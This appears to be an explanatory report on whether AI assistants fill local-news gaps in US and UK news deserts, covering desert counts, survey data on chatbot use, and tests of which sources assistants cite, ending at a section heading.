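# AI assistants as a source of local news where newspapers have closed

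## What a news desert is, and how an assistant answers a local question

A news desert is a place with no news organisation of its own. In the United States, the usual definition comes from a yearly count by the Medill School of Journalism at Northwestern University, which classes a county as a news desert if it has no locally based source of news. A ghost newspaper still publishes but contains little or no original local reporting.

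Residents of such places can now ask an AI assistant, meaning a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, or the AI summary that a search engine shows above its results. An assistant will answer a question about a school board in a county with no reporters as readily as one about the US Senate. It has nobody to send to the school board, so it depends on what other people have written. It is an intermediary, like a newspaper or an ordinary search engine, and passes on only part of what happened. A few companies run the assistants that most people use, so a fault in one of them could mislead far more towns at once than a careless weekly paper could.

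### Counting the loss

The Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) counts 238 news deserts among just over 3,100 counties. That is 26 more than a year earlier, the largest annual rise in at least five years of records, compared with a rise of six the year before. Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 newspapers closed, nearly three a week. Small independent owners were already close to failing when the price of newsprint rose by almost 18% in a year, print advertising kept shrinking and, according to Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026), visits to local papers' websites fell by half.

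Thirty of the 170 papers were in Illinois, twice as many as in Iowa, which had the second most. One company, Paddock Publications, shut more than a dozen papers in June 2026. Five counties in southern Illinois, stretching 130 miles from Alexander in the west to Edwards in the east, now have essentially no local journalism. The closest thing to a regional paper is the Southern Illinoisan, in Marion, which has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Molly Parker, an investigative reporter who used to work there, told the Medill Local News Initiative that in outlying counties such as Alexander "no one's getting there routinely". In October a nonprofit called Southern Illinois Source started up with a $100,000 grant to send students and freelancers to some of the council and school board meetings still held in those counties.

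To decide whether to count a newspaper, Medill's researchers read several editions, where they can get them, and check that it covers such things as school board and county commissioner meetings (Metzger, 2025, *State of Local News Report*). They leave out advertising sheets, community newsletters, message boards, news aggregators and AI content farms. For the Patch network, which has more than 11,000 local sites, Medill wrote a program to pull the ten latest stories from each site, and counted a site only if at least two were original reporting from the past month. It lists 535 Patch sites that pass. The other ten thousand or so carry a town's name but hardly any reporting, and a search for the town can still turn them up.

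The team also surveyed commercial television newsrooms for the first time in 2026, Metzger said in the Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). Counting more kinds of outlet can't increase the number of counties that have none, so this change doesn't explain the rise.

Counting news deserts by county misses many places with little local news. A further 1,525 counties had exactly one source in 2025, usually a weekly, and even a weekly that is partway to becoming a ghost newspaper keeps a county off the list. In large or crowded counties, the count can also hide differences between towns. Massachusetts has no desert counties, but What Works' *Digital startups are a bright spot* (2025) points out that county government there barely exists. Power sits with 351 cities and towns, and one may have a strong news outlet while the next has nothing. Los Angeles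 County, in California, has never been close to being a news desert either. Yet Gao, Lee and Murphy's *Financing dies in darkness?* (2020) recounts how the city of Bell, in that county, lost its community paper in the late 1990s, and how its town manager's pay, $72,000 in 1993, had reached $787,637 by the time Los Angeles Times reporters looked into it in 2010.

Counting journalists instead of outlets partly avoids this problem. The Local Journalist Index, which the PR software company Muck Rack produces with the campaign group Rebuild Local News, estimates the number of "local journalist equivalents". Axios' *Here's how many journalists cover your town* (2025) compares the unit to a full-time equivalent in staffing, with part-timers and big-city reporters who sometimes cover the suburbs each counted as a fraction. Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local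 News Crisis* (2026) puts the national average at 7.8 local journalist equivalents for every 100,000 people, down from about 40 in 2002, and reports that 70% of counties fall below that average.

The two ways of counting can give very different results. Modoc County, in the far north-east of California, has so few people that it looks better served than Chicago when measured by residents per outlet, as Poynter (2026) noted in July. Its score on the journalist index is 0.8 per 100,000, by the figures in O'Dwyer's *Local news collapse triggers loneliness* (2026). Since fewer than 10,000 people live there, the county has the equivalent of less than a tenth of one full-time journalist.

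For the index, Rebuild Local News and Muck Rack analyzed 4.2 million articles from the first three months of 2026 and found no education story naming a local community in 77% of counties. That share is probably too high, because their filter kept only the 181,949 articles with a confirmed local place in them, about 58 per county for the quarter, and will have missed some school stories whose location the software could not identify. Even so, a county could lose much of its education coverage without becoming a desert. Comparisons with the 2025 edition need care because the method has since changed, and Rebuild Local News treats 2026 as a new baseline. The 2025 edition found that more than a third of counties lacked even one full-time local reporter, according to NewscastStudio's *Index reveals one in three U.S. counties lacks full-time local news coverage* (2025).

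British researchers count news deserts by local authority district, a useful unit because nearly every district has its own council to report on. The Public Interest News Foundation's *UK Local News Report* (2025) found 37 deserts in October 2025, about one district in ten, with 4.4 million people living in them. Twenty-seven were "absolute" deserts, which no local outlet covers. The other ten were "relative" deserts, which have no dedicated outlet but get some coverage from a neighbouring area's title, according to the foundation's *Local news launches, closures, and the state of play in 2025* (2025). A policy paper that the UK government published in March 2026 uses the same count and also cites a survey in which 10% of adults in England did not know of any local news provider where they lived. That is larger than the share of people who live in deserts, so some of these adults presumably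 have a local outlet they have never come across.

### What happens after a paper closes

Counties without local news differ from other counties in ways that would matter even if they had a newspaper. In 2025, the median household income in Medill's news deserts was $61,595, against $77,719 nationally; 20.5% of adults had a degree, against 36.2%; and almost 80% of the deserts were in predominantly rural counties. If fewer people vote there, the reason might be poverty, distance or the missing newspaper, and a simple comparison with other counties can't show which. Many published figures are only correlations of this kind, including two chosen by Rebuild Local News, a group that campaigns for local news. It reports that counties in the bottom fifth for journalists average 40 on an index of voting, volunteering and giving, against 58 in the top fifth, and that states with fewer journalists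 face borrowing costs about 17% above average.

Finance researchers Gao, Lee and Murphy came closer to establishing a cause. American towns, counties and school districts borrow by selling bonds. Lenders want a higher yield (the annual return on a bond) when they think a government is wasteful or can't easily see what it is doing. The researchers traced every US daily newspaper from 1996 to 2015, identified 204 counties that lost one, and compared local bond yields before the loss with yields from the third year afterwards. Yields rose by 5.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on newly issued bonds, and by 10.6 on bonds that depend on the income of a single project, where money is easier to misuse.

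A declining local economy could produce the same pattern by closing the paper and making lenders wary. Gao and colleagues therefore compared each county with a neighbour of similar population that still had its paper, because a regional slump would affect both, and the gap was still 7.3 basis points. Yields rose by 10.3 basis points when a county lost one of only a few papers, but losing one of many had no detectable effect. A general slump would not easily explain that difference. Another test used Craigslist, the classified advertising website, which spread gradually across the country and took advertising away from newspapers. Its arrival made a closure about ten percentage points more likely, and the closures it caused raised yields by four to six basis points.

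This is good evidence that newspaper closures cost taxpayers money, but it has limits. The study's headline cost of $650,000 per bond issue assumes a rise of ten basis points on $65 million over ten years; a rise of 5.5 basis points would cost about $360,000. Just over half of the 296 newspapers that dropped out of the data had cut back to fewer than four days a week rather than closed, although the study reports much the same result without them. The most important limit for southern Illinois is that the study excludes 1,863 counties that had no daily newspaper at any time in the period. Most of the newspapers closing now are small, and most of the country's newspapers are weeklies. The effect may well be in the same direction for them, but its size can't be assumed to be the same.

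In the same study, the internet did not reduce the effect of newspaper closures on yields, at least up to 2015. Yields rose about as much in states with high internet use as in states with low use. Online sources mostly passed along news that someone else still had to gather.

The evidence on voting is thinner. *Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior* (Darr, Hitt and Dunaway, 2018) studied split-ticket voting, where people back one party for president and another for the Senate. It measured this as the gap between Barack Obama's share of a county's vote in 2012 and the Democratic Senate candidate's share. The study matched 66 counties that had lost a paper between 2009 and 2012 with 77 counties in the same states that had similar incomes, ages, education, racial make-up, broadband provision and past voting. The gap was 1.9 percentage points smaller where a paper had closed, so people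 there were voting more closely along party lines. The estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could plausibly be from roughly a tenth of a point to almost four points.

As a check, Darr and colleagues ran the same comparison on 25 counties whose papers closed in 2013 or 2014, after the election, and found no such difference. This makes their result more credible, but matching can only account for factors that somebody has measured. They could not match on earlier split-ticket voting, because most of the counties had no Senate race in 2008, and they calculated that an unmeasured factor that doubled the odds of a closure would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. The study is therefore only suggestive, and weaker evidence than the bond study, which is fairly strong. Voters who had lost their paper were no more likely to leave the Senate line blank, and the researchers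 think these voters relied more on party labels and national news to choose a candidate.

*An evaluation of online information acquisition in US news deserts* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that people in news deserts visit low-quality news sites more than people elsewhere. The study used anonymised browsing records from millions of people who used Microsoft's Edge browser in August and September 2021. It defined news deserts as counties without a local newspaper, which differs slightly from Medill's present definition. In the median desert county, low-quality news sites got 721 views per million page requests, compared with 1,461 in the median county with two or more papers. After the researchers adjusted for population, income, education and other factors, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Search engines and social media were no more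 likely to send desert residents to such sites than people elsewhere. "Pink slime" sites, which present partisan or corporate material as local news, had almost no visitors anywhere. Desert residents read more national news, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the researchers' three models.

These too are correlations, from two months of desktop browsing, which skews towards older people. A false rumour read in a Facebook group would not count as a visit to a low-quality site, and the Medill Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025) reports a later Medill survey in which about half of desert residents relied on non-journalistic sources. Still, the Edge study is the best large-scale test of the idea that low-quality information fills the gap when a paper closes, and its results count against that idea. In 2021, most of these places had a gap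 that had not been filled. ChatGPT came out the following year. When a search engine has nothing on last night's council meeting, it returns links about other things, and the person searching can tell that it found nothing. An assistant given the same question writes a paragraph, which may not show that the information is missing.

### One question, from the council chamber to the screen

In an invented town in one of the five Illinois counties, the agenda for Tuesday's council meeting lists a proposal to raise water rates by 15%. After an hour of complaints from the audience, the council cuts the increase to 9% and passes it four to three. On Thursday, a resident who was at work during the meeting asks an assistant, "What did the council decide about the water rates?"

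An assistant can answer a local question from its training alone or search the web first. Its answers are written by a language model, which the developer has trained on a very large body of text collected up to some date. From that training the model can answer many questions, such as what a water rate is or how an ordinance passes, but not how the council voted last Tuesday, after the training ended. For that the assistant needs retrieval, which means searching for pages and reading them before it answers. In a typical chatbot, the model either answers directly or requests a search, depending on its training and the company's instructions, while a summary in a search engine already has search results to work from. A question about a recent decision will normally trigger a search.

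When an assistant answers from its training data alone, it relies on old text, and there is very little of that about a small town. If the county's paper covered disputes over the waterworks for forty years, some of that coverage may be in the training data, but it ends when the paper closed. For later events, the model has little to go on except what small towns generally do, which is raise water rates. Such a guess will often be right, which makes the wrong ones hard to spot.

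Next the assistant has to turn the question into search terms. The resident didn't name the town, and the assistant may or may not have a rough location from the phone or from earlier in the conversation. Place names can also be ambiguous. The seat of Alexander County is Cairo, but there are also Cairos in Georgia and Egypt. News coverage of the meeting would have made this step easier, because a headline such as "Water bills to rise 9% in January" uses the words that people search with. But the town's own document is more likely to have a title like "An ordinance amending Chapter 52 of the municipal code".

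The search system then returns a ranked list of pages, and the assistant opens a few and passes their text to the model with the question. If a reporter had attended the council meeting, there would probably be a story by Wednesday giving the vote, the new rate, the date it starts and the fact that the council had first considered 15%. The assistant would have little to do except shorten the story, if the paper lets AI companies read its site.

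Without a reporter, the best hope is the council's own official account of its work, which may not exist yet on Thursday. The Illinois Open Meetings Act gives a council 30 days to approve its minutes, or until its second regular meeting afterwards if that is later. The council must post them online only if full-time staff maintain its website. There may be a video of the meeting with no transcript, or a scanned document that the assistant cannot read. That leaves the agenda, last year's table of charges, a story about a rate rise in some other town, and perhaps one of those pages with the right name at the top and no reporting underneath. This is a data void, a question with so few good pages about it that any page, true or false, can supply the answer.

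The same question might get a better answer in Britain, even in a district with no paper, because the BBC pays for a Local Democracy Reporting Service whose journalists cover councils. Their stories are the kind of page that the search in Illinois fails to find. Local authorities and journalists interviewed for the UK government's *Local news provision and local public service performance* credited the service with getting meetings and decisions reported where local journalism has declined, though they had reason to speak well of it.

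If the model has only the agenda to work from, the correct answer is that water rates were up for discussion on Tuesday and that no record of the outcome was found. This is honest but not very useful, though it does direct the resident to the town clerk. The likely wrong answer is that the council raised rates by 15%, which presents a proposal as a decision and reads as smoothly as a true statement. The model can also confuse last year's vote with this year's, or the other town's with this town's. These errors aren't specific to this council. A model that tends to report agenda items as decisions will have that tendency in all five counties, and in any other county where the agenda is the only source.

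A month or two later the answer may be much better. If the council has posted its minutes, the assistant can report the 9% increase and the four-to-three vote. It can also go through a long budget document for anyone who asks, which a small weekly would never have had the staff to do. But it still has only the council's version. The minutes may reduce an hour of angry complaint to one line, and they will not show whether the figures behind the increase were sound. An assistant also cannot retrieve a fact that nobody has uncovered. People in Bell had wondered for years how their officials could afford to live as they did, and they needed somebody to go and find out what the salaries were.

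The last step is the citation. Some assistants have the model mark the source page for each statement as it writes, and others match sentences to pages afterwards. The link shows which page the assistant connects with a sentence, but the page may not support it. If a reporter had covered the meeting, the link would lead to a signed story, and the resident could call its author. In the town without a reporter, the sentence about a 15% rise links to a real document on the council's website, with the town seal and the 15% figure on it. To catch the mistake, the resident has to open the document and notice that it dates from before the meeting.

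## How many people ask assistants about local affairs

Only the companies that run the assistants can count how many real residents ask questions like the one about the water rates. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published one rough figure. In *A Different Path on Local News*, an early 2026 issue of its policy newsletter, Cohen put demand for local news in ChatGPT at about a million prompts (individual user messages) a week.

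Most of these prompts were about community events and local businesses; crime and emergency response; or legislation, courts and public policy. With the arrival of Winter Storm Fern, the share about weather, disasters and school closures more than quadrupled after 17 January, making this one of the largest topics.

OpenAI did not explain how it decided that a prompt was about local news, and a different rule could greatly change the total. A question about which diner opens on Sundays concerns a local business, but few people would call the answer news. The newsletter also left out which countries the prompts came from and weather's share before the storm, so the rise could have been from 2% to 8% or from 5% to 20%. A million prompts may come from far fewer than a million people, because people who ask follow-up questions send several. OpenAI published the figure while announcing that it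 would extend its funding of Axios' local newsletters, when it had a reason to show that people wanted local news from ChatGPT.

Even if the figure of a million local-news prompts a week is accurate, it is a tiny part of ChatGPT's traffic. Axios' *Altman plans D.C. push to "democratize" AI economic benefits* (July 2025) reported, from OpenAI's data, that users were sending more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, over 330 million of them from the United States. Local news would then make up about 0.006% of all prompts, or one in 17,500. If every local-news prompt came from the United States, local news would still be only about 0.04% of American prompts, or one in 2,300. The traffic totals are about six months older than the local-news figure, so the true shares are smaller if ChatGPT's traffic grew in between.

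A million prompts a week from some 340 million Americans is about three for every thousand people. At that rate, a county of 5,000 would send 15 a week, far fewer than the number of people who read even a small weekly paper. But the count covers only ChatGPT, leaving out Gemini and the summaries in Google's search results.

### What the surveys ask

None of the main surveys gives a figure for how many people use assistants for local news. The closest is Medill's, mentioned earlier, which found that about half of news desert residents relied on non-journalistic sources. According to MediaPost's *Starved For News*, the polling firm Qualtrics questioned 1,000 people for it, half in news deserts and half in counties with plenty of news. Pew Research Center's *Local News Fact Sheet* (2026) covers local news nationwide. The main sources on chatbots are the Media Insight Project's *The Evolving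 News Landscape* and the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The first is an American survey by several journalism organisations and the pollster NORC, and the second is a chapter of the institute's international Digital News Report.

| Survey | Who and when | What it asked | Result for assistants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medill and Qualtrics, as reported by MediaPost | 500 people in US news deserts and 500 in well-served counties, 22 July to 8 August 2025 | Which sources they rely on for local news | None reported |
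| Pew Research Center | US adults, 8 to 14 December 2025 | Whether they often or sometimes get local news and information from each source on a list | Not on the list |
| Media Insight Project | 1,092 US adults, 5 to 8 February 2026 | How often they get news and information of any kind from each source on a list | 23% at least weekly, 69% never |
| Reuters Institute | People in dozens of countries, published June 2026 | Whether they use AI chatbots for news each week, and what their main source of news is | 10% weekly, 1% main source |

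In the news deserts, 42% of people used social media groups or pages for local news, 41% local television, 35% search engines, 33% friends and family, and 30% influencers. beSpacific's *With no local news, those in news deserts turn to social media*, which quotes Medill's account, specifies that the figures for social media groups and television are for daily use. Assistants don't appear among the published results, but that doesn't show that nobody used them, since the questionnaire may not have offered them as an answer.

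People in the deserts followed news at nearly the same rate as people in well-served counties and seemed satisfied with what they had, according to Briefly's *Many people who live in "local news deserts" don't feel deprived*. Some of their news was proper journalism from outside the county. The media analyst Gordon Borrell, commenting on the MediaPost article, pointed to regional radio newsrooms in North Dakota and Nebraska that cover counties on the desert list. People who don't think they are missing anything have little reason to try an assistant for local news, even if it would tell them something useful.

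Assistants compete with many other sources of local news. According to Pew, 65% of American adults at least sometimes got local news from a television station in December 2025, 52% from online forums such as Facebook groups, and 40% directly from local government agencies or officials, up from 30% in 2018. People who get local news from assistants might have chosen "other online-only sources", which rose from 15% in 2018 to 42% in 2025. But that category also includes many ordinary news websites, and it had already reached 33% in early 2024, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from AI. The share of adults who follow local news very closely, from any source, fell from 37% in 2016 to 21% in 2025.

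The two surveys that cover chatbots report figures of 23% of American adults a week and 10% of people internationally. The gap comes partly from the difference in countries and probably partly from the wording. The Media Insight Project asked about "news and information" and told people to include sports, traffic and weather, so someone who asks ChatGPT whether it will rain on Saturday could count.

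The same survey shows how much wording alone can change the figure. Asked how often they got news from chatbots, 69% of adults answered "never". Asked how much confidence they had in the news they got from chatbots, with the option of saying they didn't get any, only 50% chose that option. It seems that nearly a fifth of adults rated a source they had said they never used. They may have been thinking of AI answers in search results, or just giving an opinion of chatbots. The difference is far larger than the survey's sampling error of about four points, so any single percentage for "people who get news from AI" is somewhat suspect.

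The Media Insight Project asked separately about local news, but AI assistants were not among the possible answers, which were local news outlets, local organisations, strangers who post online, and people one knows. The local topics that adults most often said they followed regularly were weather or traffic (66%), crime and public safety (50%) and local government or politics (41%). Given the interest in weather, the jump in ChatGPT prompts during the storm is unsurprising, and a large count of "local news" prompts could include little about councils.

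Internationally, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year. The Reuters Institute attributes most of the rise to southern and eastern Europe and parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Britain and the United States are not on that list. Use is highest among young people (17% in the youngest age group, compared with 5% in the oldest) and the heaviest news consumers (18%, compared with 7% of people who look at the news once a day). So the typical user doesn't much resemble someone who asks ChatGPT because their only local paper has closed.

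### What people ask for

Interviews give a better idea of what people want from the answers. The Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI) interviewed 27 people in the United States and 26 in India who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news at least somewhat closely. They shared their screens to show how they used the chatbots and went through some of their old conversations. CNTI chose people for variety, so its interviews can show what kinds of questions people ask but not how common each kind is in the population.

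Only one of the Americans regularly asked for local headlines, using Gemini to get the latest for a zip code. This person liked getting a summary instead of pages of links, but also got alerts from news outlets and saw what friends and family shared. Nobody in either country relied on chatbots alone to find out what was going on. Some avoided them for the latest news because they had received outdated answers. CNTI saw several people get such answers, including last year's sports schedule.

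The interviewees mostly wanted help with something they had to do or decide. One American switched between ChatGPT, Gemini and law firms' websites to learn about their rights while immigration agents were active in the area. Another had asked about the federal government shutdown and was pleased with the suggestion to go to food pantries and stock up. Questions like these often need a local answer, but the people asking may not think of them as news. A survey about getting news could miss them, and so could OpenAI's count.

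An assistant's answers about local affairs depend on somebody having collected the facts. In part of New Jersey, the Jersey Bee, a local news outlet, keeps a database of food pantries with verified opening hours and eligibility rules. An assistant could give a good answer from a page like that. In a county with no outlet, there may be no such page, and the assistant would suggest going to a food pantry without naming one that is open.

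In 2025, a voter asked ChatGPT for the pros and cons of the candidates for mayor and district commissioner on a city ballot, and the reply left some candidates out. When the voter asked about the others, ChatGPT gave what it had found but cautioned that public sources were limited and that the answer was only a starting point. The voter then asked about the referendum questions on the same ballot. ChatGPT could not find a definitive text, only a mention on the city's official sites that the ballot would include such questions.

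Finally, the voter described themselves as an apartment owner who wanted a safer city and more jobs, and asked which candidates would be the best choice. ChatGPT declined to recommend anyone but, by CNTI's account, ended up emphasising that specific candidates matched those priorities. ChatGPT had acknowledged in its earlier replies what information was missing, as it should when answering the water-rates question, but the voter still asked for a recommendation and got something close to one, even though ChatGPT had found little about some of the candidates. The conversation took at least four prompts, so one voter could account for four of OpenAI's million.

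The Reuters Institute asked chatbot users in 45 countries how they used chatbots for news. The most common use was asking a follow-up question, which 42% of users did, while 35% got the latest news and 33% asked whether a source was reliable. In a news desert, there may be no story to ask a follow-up question about. People there could still ask about a rumour from a Facebook group, but the assistant might find nothing to check it against.

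### AI summaries in search engines

Some people read AI-written answers without opening a chatbot. In Medill's survey, 35% of residents of news deserts used search engines for local news. Any who read an AI summary in their search results might reasonably tell a pollster that they never get news from ChatGPT or Gemini.

AI summaries in search results could reach more people than chatbots do. In the Media Insight Project's survey, 53% of American adults got news from search engines at least weekly, more than twice the share for chatbots. No figure shows how many of their searches were about local matters or how many produced an AI summary. The 35% in Medill's survey is therefore a very rough guide to how many residents of news deserts could see AI summaries of local news, and it doesn't measure how many do.

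Google also withholds its summaries, called AI Overviews, from some news searches. According to the Reuters Institute, it disables them particularly for breaking or developing stories and shows a row of links to original reporting instead. The institute's example was searches about the Iran war, which many news organisations were covering. In a county with no newspaper, there may be no original reporting about a water-rate vote to link to, and Google's software may not classify the search as news. In that case, summaries would be more likely to appear where there is the least reporting to base them on. This is a plausible guess, but only tests with real local searches could confirm it.

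The browsing study by Greene and colleagues can't settle the matter because its records are from 2021, before these summaries existed. It also measured only which sites people went on to visit, so it would miss anyone who read a wrong summary and closed the browser.

Whether people open the sources matters, since the resident with the water-rates question could find the mistake only by reading the council's document. Across 27 countries, 4% of everyone the Reuters Institute surveyed said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source. That is a little under half of the 9% who used chatbots for news. Survey answers about such habits aren't very reliable, and some people probably exaggerate how often they check. The figure for search engines was 19% of everyone surveyed, but it doesn't distinguish people who had seen an AI summary from people who had seen only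 links.

### Whether assistants are a primary source

Calling assistants a primary source of local news in these counties would require evidence that residents turn to them for it more than to television, Facebook groups or neighbours. Researchers would have to ask residents about chatbots and search summaries, preferably in separate questions. They would also need to ask whether people act on the answers, because someone who tries ChatGPT and then phones the town clerk is relying on the clerk.

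The survey should also cover each topic separately. The Reuters Institute's *Local news* (2025) asked people in 45 countries which source was best for each kind of local information they had looked up in the past week. On average, local news media led search engines and social media by 16 percentage points for local politics. Search engines and social media led by 11 points for services such as bus times and weather, and by 23 for buying and selling. Only 32% of people had looked up anything about local politics or government that week. If assistants follow the same pattern, most people could be using them to check bus timetables long before many depend on them for news of council votes.

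The evidence for calling assistants a primary source is weak. Only 1% of people in the Digital News Report named AI as their main source of news. In the Media Insight Project's survey, 10% of American adults got news of any kind from a chatbot at least once a day, whereas 42% of news desert residents used social media groups for local news daily. To match those groups, chatbots would need to be about four times as popular for local news in the deserts as they are for all news nationally. People with no local paper might have more reason to ask a chatbot, but the surveys give no evidence of a difference that large. Search summaries could narrow the gap. It could also narrow over time, since 46% of American teenagers already get news from chatbots at least weekly.

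None of these surveys measures the use of assistants inside news deserts. *Study reveals information gaps in 'news desert' counties* (2025) describes another survey in such places, of 128 people in three North Dakota counties without a local newspaper, but it was designed to study civic engagement and possible support for better local news. Medill has since looked closely at what people in and around Chicago think of AI, and *The Medill Survey 2026* (Edgerly and Franklin, 2026) reports that respondents distrust AI news. However, conditions there are very different from those in southern Illinois.

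Existing national surveys could help if researchers matched respondents to a list of news deserts. *Local News Deserts and Their Impact on Young News Consumers* (Broaddus, Sterrett and Meza Hernandez) combined a news-desert database with survey data from 2022, which is too early to show much about ChatGPT. Repeating this now would be difficult because deserts make up less than 8% of American counties and are mostly rural, so a national sample of about 1,100 adults would probably include well under 80 of their residents. A pollster would have to seek them out, as Medill did in 2025, and include assistants in the list of sources.

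## Where assistants get local answers: a test on 100 UK towns

Outsiders can't see what residents ask ChatGPT, but they can ask it about a town and note which websites it links to. In 2026 the company Searchable did this for 100 UK towns and cities. Waugh (2026) described the results in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*, an article for the trade publication Press Gazette. Searchable put 20 questions about each place to five assistants: ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and two features of Google's search engine, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The questions covered crime, planning, housing, roads, council decisions, sport, events and where to find local news.

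The researchers sent 30,000 prompts. Asking five assistants 20 questions about each of 100 places takes 10,000 prompts, so they presumably asked everything three times, which is sensible because an assistant's answer can change from one attempt to the next. The answers contained 244,725 citations, about eight each, to some 10,000 websites.

ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and local news sources for 0.9%. For questions about crime, police websites made up 57.8% of the sources and appeared in 95.9% of the answers. Only about one in ten UK districts is a news desert, so most of these places probably had a local outlet that ChatGPT could have used.

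### What each percentage is a share of

Waugh also reports that 21.2% of ChatGPT's citations went to local newspapers and 18.8% to national ones, even though the questions were local. The 21.2% and the 0.9% can't be shares of the same total. The 21.2% is most likely a share of citations to news sources only. For example, if 50 of 1,000 links led to news sources, and ten or eleven of those led to local papers, local papers would have about 21% of the news links but only 1% of all links.

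The 0.9% is still puzzling, because Waugh calls it a share of questions. At least one of the 20 questions was about where to find local news, and ChatGPT could hardly answer that without linking to a local outlet. If it did so every time, that question alone would bring the share to 5%. Waugh gives the figure while comparing councils' own updates with reporting on councils, so it may cover only questions about councils, or it may count only the main type of source for each question. Either way, it only weakly supports the claim that ChatGPT uses local news in fewer than 1% of all its local answers.

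Police websites appear to account for 57.8% of the citations in crime answers, and 95.9% of crime answers had at least one police link. If a crime answer had the average eight links, four or five would lead to police websites and the others could include a newspaper. The police were therefore usually the largest source, but often not the only one.

Wales Online was the only local title in ChatGPT's top 20 news sources. It came 18th, behind several national papers, Wikipedia and Facebook. The ranking favours national papers because they can turn up in answers about any of the 100 places, while a town's weekly is relevant to only one. A weekly could appear in every answer about its own town and still rank far below the top 20.

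### Why another test found the opposite

Searchable sells tools that help brands track and improve their visibility in AI answers, so it benefits when publishers hear that they are almost invisible. MHP Group (2026), a public relations firm, got a very different result in April when it asked 100 questions about the UK's local elections over seven days. About 80% of the citations were to "earned media" (coverage that nobody has paid for, mostly journalism). That result suits MHP, because public relations firms work to get their clients into the news.

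Both results could still be right. An election campaign changes daily, and British councils have to be careful about what they publish during one. MHP observed that official sources "tend to lag". By contrast, the council's website has a permanent page on how to object to a planning application, a subject that might never appear in the news. The mix of questions can therefore matter as much as the choice of assistant, and neither firm's headline percentage would hold for a different mix.

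The sources an assistant links to also depend on which publishers' sites it can access. When Poynter (2024) used ChatGPT's search to look up politics in Florida cities, the largest local papers were missing from the links. Two of them were suing OpenAI, and others had no licensing deal with it. Only 32 of the first 100 links led to newsrooms without such a deal. More recently, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* examined 12,600 answers from six chatbots and found a BBC link in 28.5% of Grok 4's answers, 0.2% of GPT-5's and none of Claude's. The researchers attributed this mainly to differences in scraping policy and licensing. *Revealed*, by the British think tank IPPR, also found that the BBC was absent from ChatGPT's and Gemini's sources in a test of 100 news queries.

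This weakens the hope that Britain's BBC-funded council reporters will improve what assistants tell people about councils. Local papers also carry these reporters' stories, so ChatGPT doesn't need the BBC's website to find them, but by Searchable's count it seldom links to local papers either. Large newsrooms have trouble being found too. The Manchester Evening News had 28 journalists working on the 2025 attack on Heaton Park Synagogue. *Manchester Evening News editor says Google AI summaries hurt local journalism* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes the editor, Sarah Lester, as saying that the paper's coverage appeared on page eight of Google. An assistant that opens only the first few search results would miss it.

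Any count of sources can also go out of date quickly. A few weeks after Searchable's results came out, Crowe (2026) reported in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations to major publishers had fallen by up to 90%, although the publishers' Google rankings were stable.

### What an official source leaves out

Suppose police arrest a man outside a pub in an English town late one Saturday, and he ends up in hospital. The force puts a short statement on its website. On Monday, someone who lives opposite the pub asks an assistant what happened.

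| | On the police website | What a reporter could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The arrest | Officers attended a disturbance at 11.40pm and arrested a 24-year-old man on suspicion of assaulting a constable | Two people at the bus stop say he was walking away, and one of them filmed it |
| The injury | He went to hospital as a precaution | His sister says his wrist is broken |
| Oversight | Nothing | Whether the force has referred the case to the Independent Office for Police Conduct, as it must after a serious injury such as a fracture |
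| The outcome | Nothing after the weekend | Prosecutors dropped the charge in March |

An assistant that relies on the police statement could repeat it accurately and still mislead the neighbour, who wouldn't learn that anyone disputes it. Checking the answer against the statement would reveal no mistake. Asking a second assistant wouldn't help either, since both would probably agree just from having read the same statement. An error in the statement would mislead people only in the area the force covers, whereas a model's habit of dropping the words "police say" could mislead people anywhere.

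Official sources, such as council websites, can also leave out problems that officials haven't noticed. A slight majority of the local authority officials interviewed for the UK government's study of local news said that newspapers can alert them to new issues. One said a paper had told the council about misinformation that would otherwise have caused a riot.

The reporter in this example is unusually good. Many local crime stories are little more than the police statement under a new headline, so an assistant loses nothing by linking straight to the police. Other local coverage may have little local content. In *The hollowing out of local newspapers*, Bisiani, Gulyas and colleagues (2026) found that moving editorial work from individual towns to regional hubs had made it easier for a major British publisher to run the same material across its titles. If ChatGPT cited these papers more often,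 its answers might not contain much more local reporting.

For many everyday questions, the official page is the best source. The council decides when it empties the bins, what a parking permit costs and when applications for school places close. A newspaper can only copy these details, and its article stays online after they change. Some of Searchable's questions about roads, housing and planning may have been of this kind, and if so, much of the 81.3% is good news. This fits the Reuters Institute's finding that people prefer local news media for politics but not for services.

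Reliance on official sources is mainly a problem when an official body describes its own conduct. A council is the definitive source for the price of a permit, but not for whether it handled a planning dispute fairly. Searchable's totals combine both kinds of question. To show how often residents get only one side of a dispute, the researchers would have to separate these questions and check whether the answers used any other source.

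Some questions, such as which candidate to vote for, have no official answer. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that ChatGPT was citing a network of these sites when asked about competitive US House races. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) gives the details. ChatGPT cited at least one article from the network in 19 answers, about half of those in NPR's test. When NPR asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann, and NPR could not find out who ran it.

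Google's products did not promote these sites, so an assistant can search the same web without using them as sources. ChatGPT does not avoid every site that looks like local news. For a question that no council or police force would answer, it used a site that had a town's name and regularly published articles on the subject.

### Whether the answer names its source

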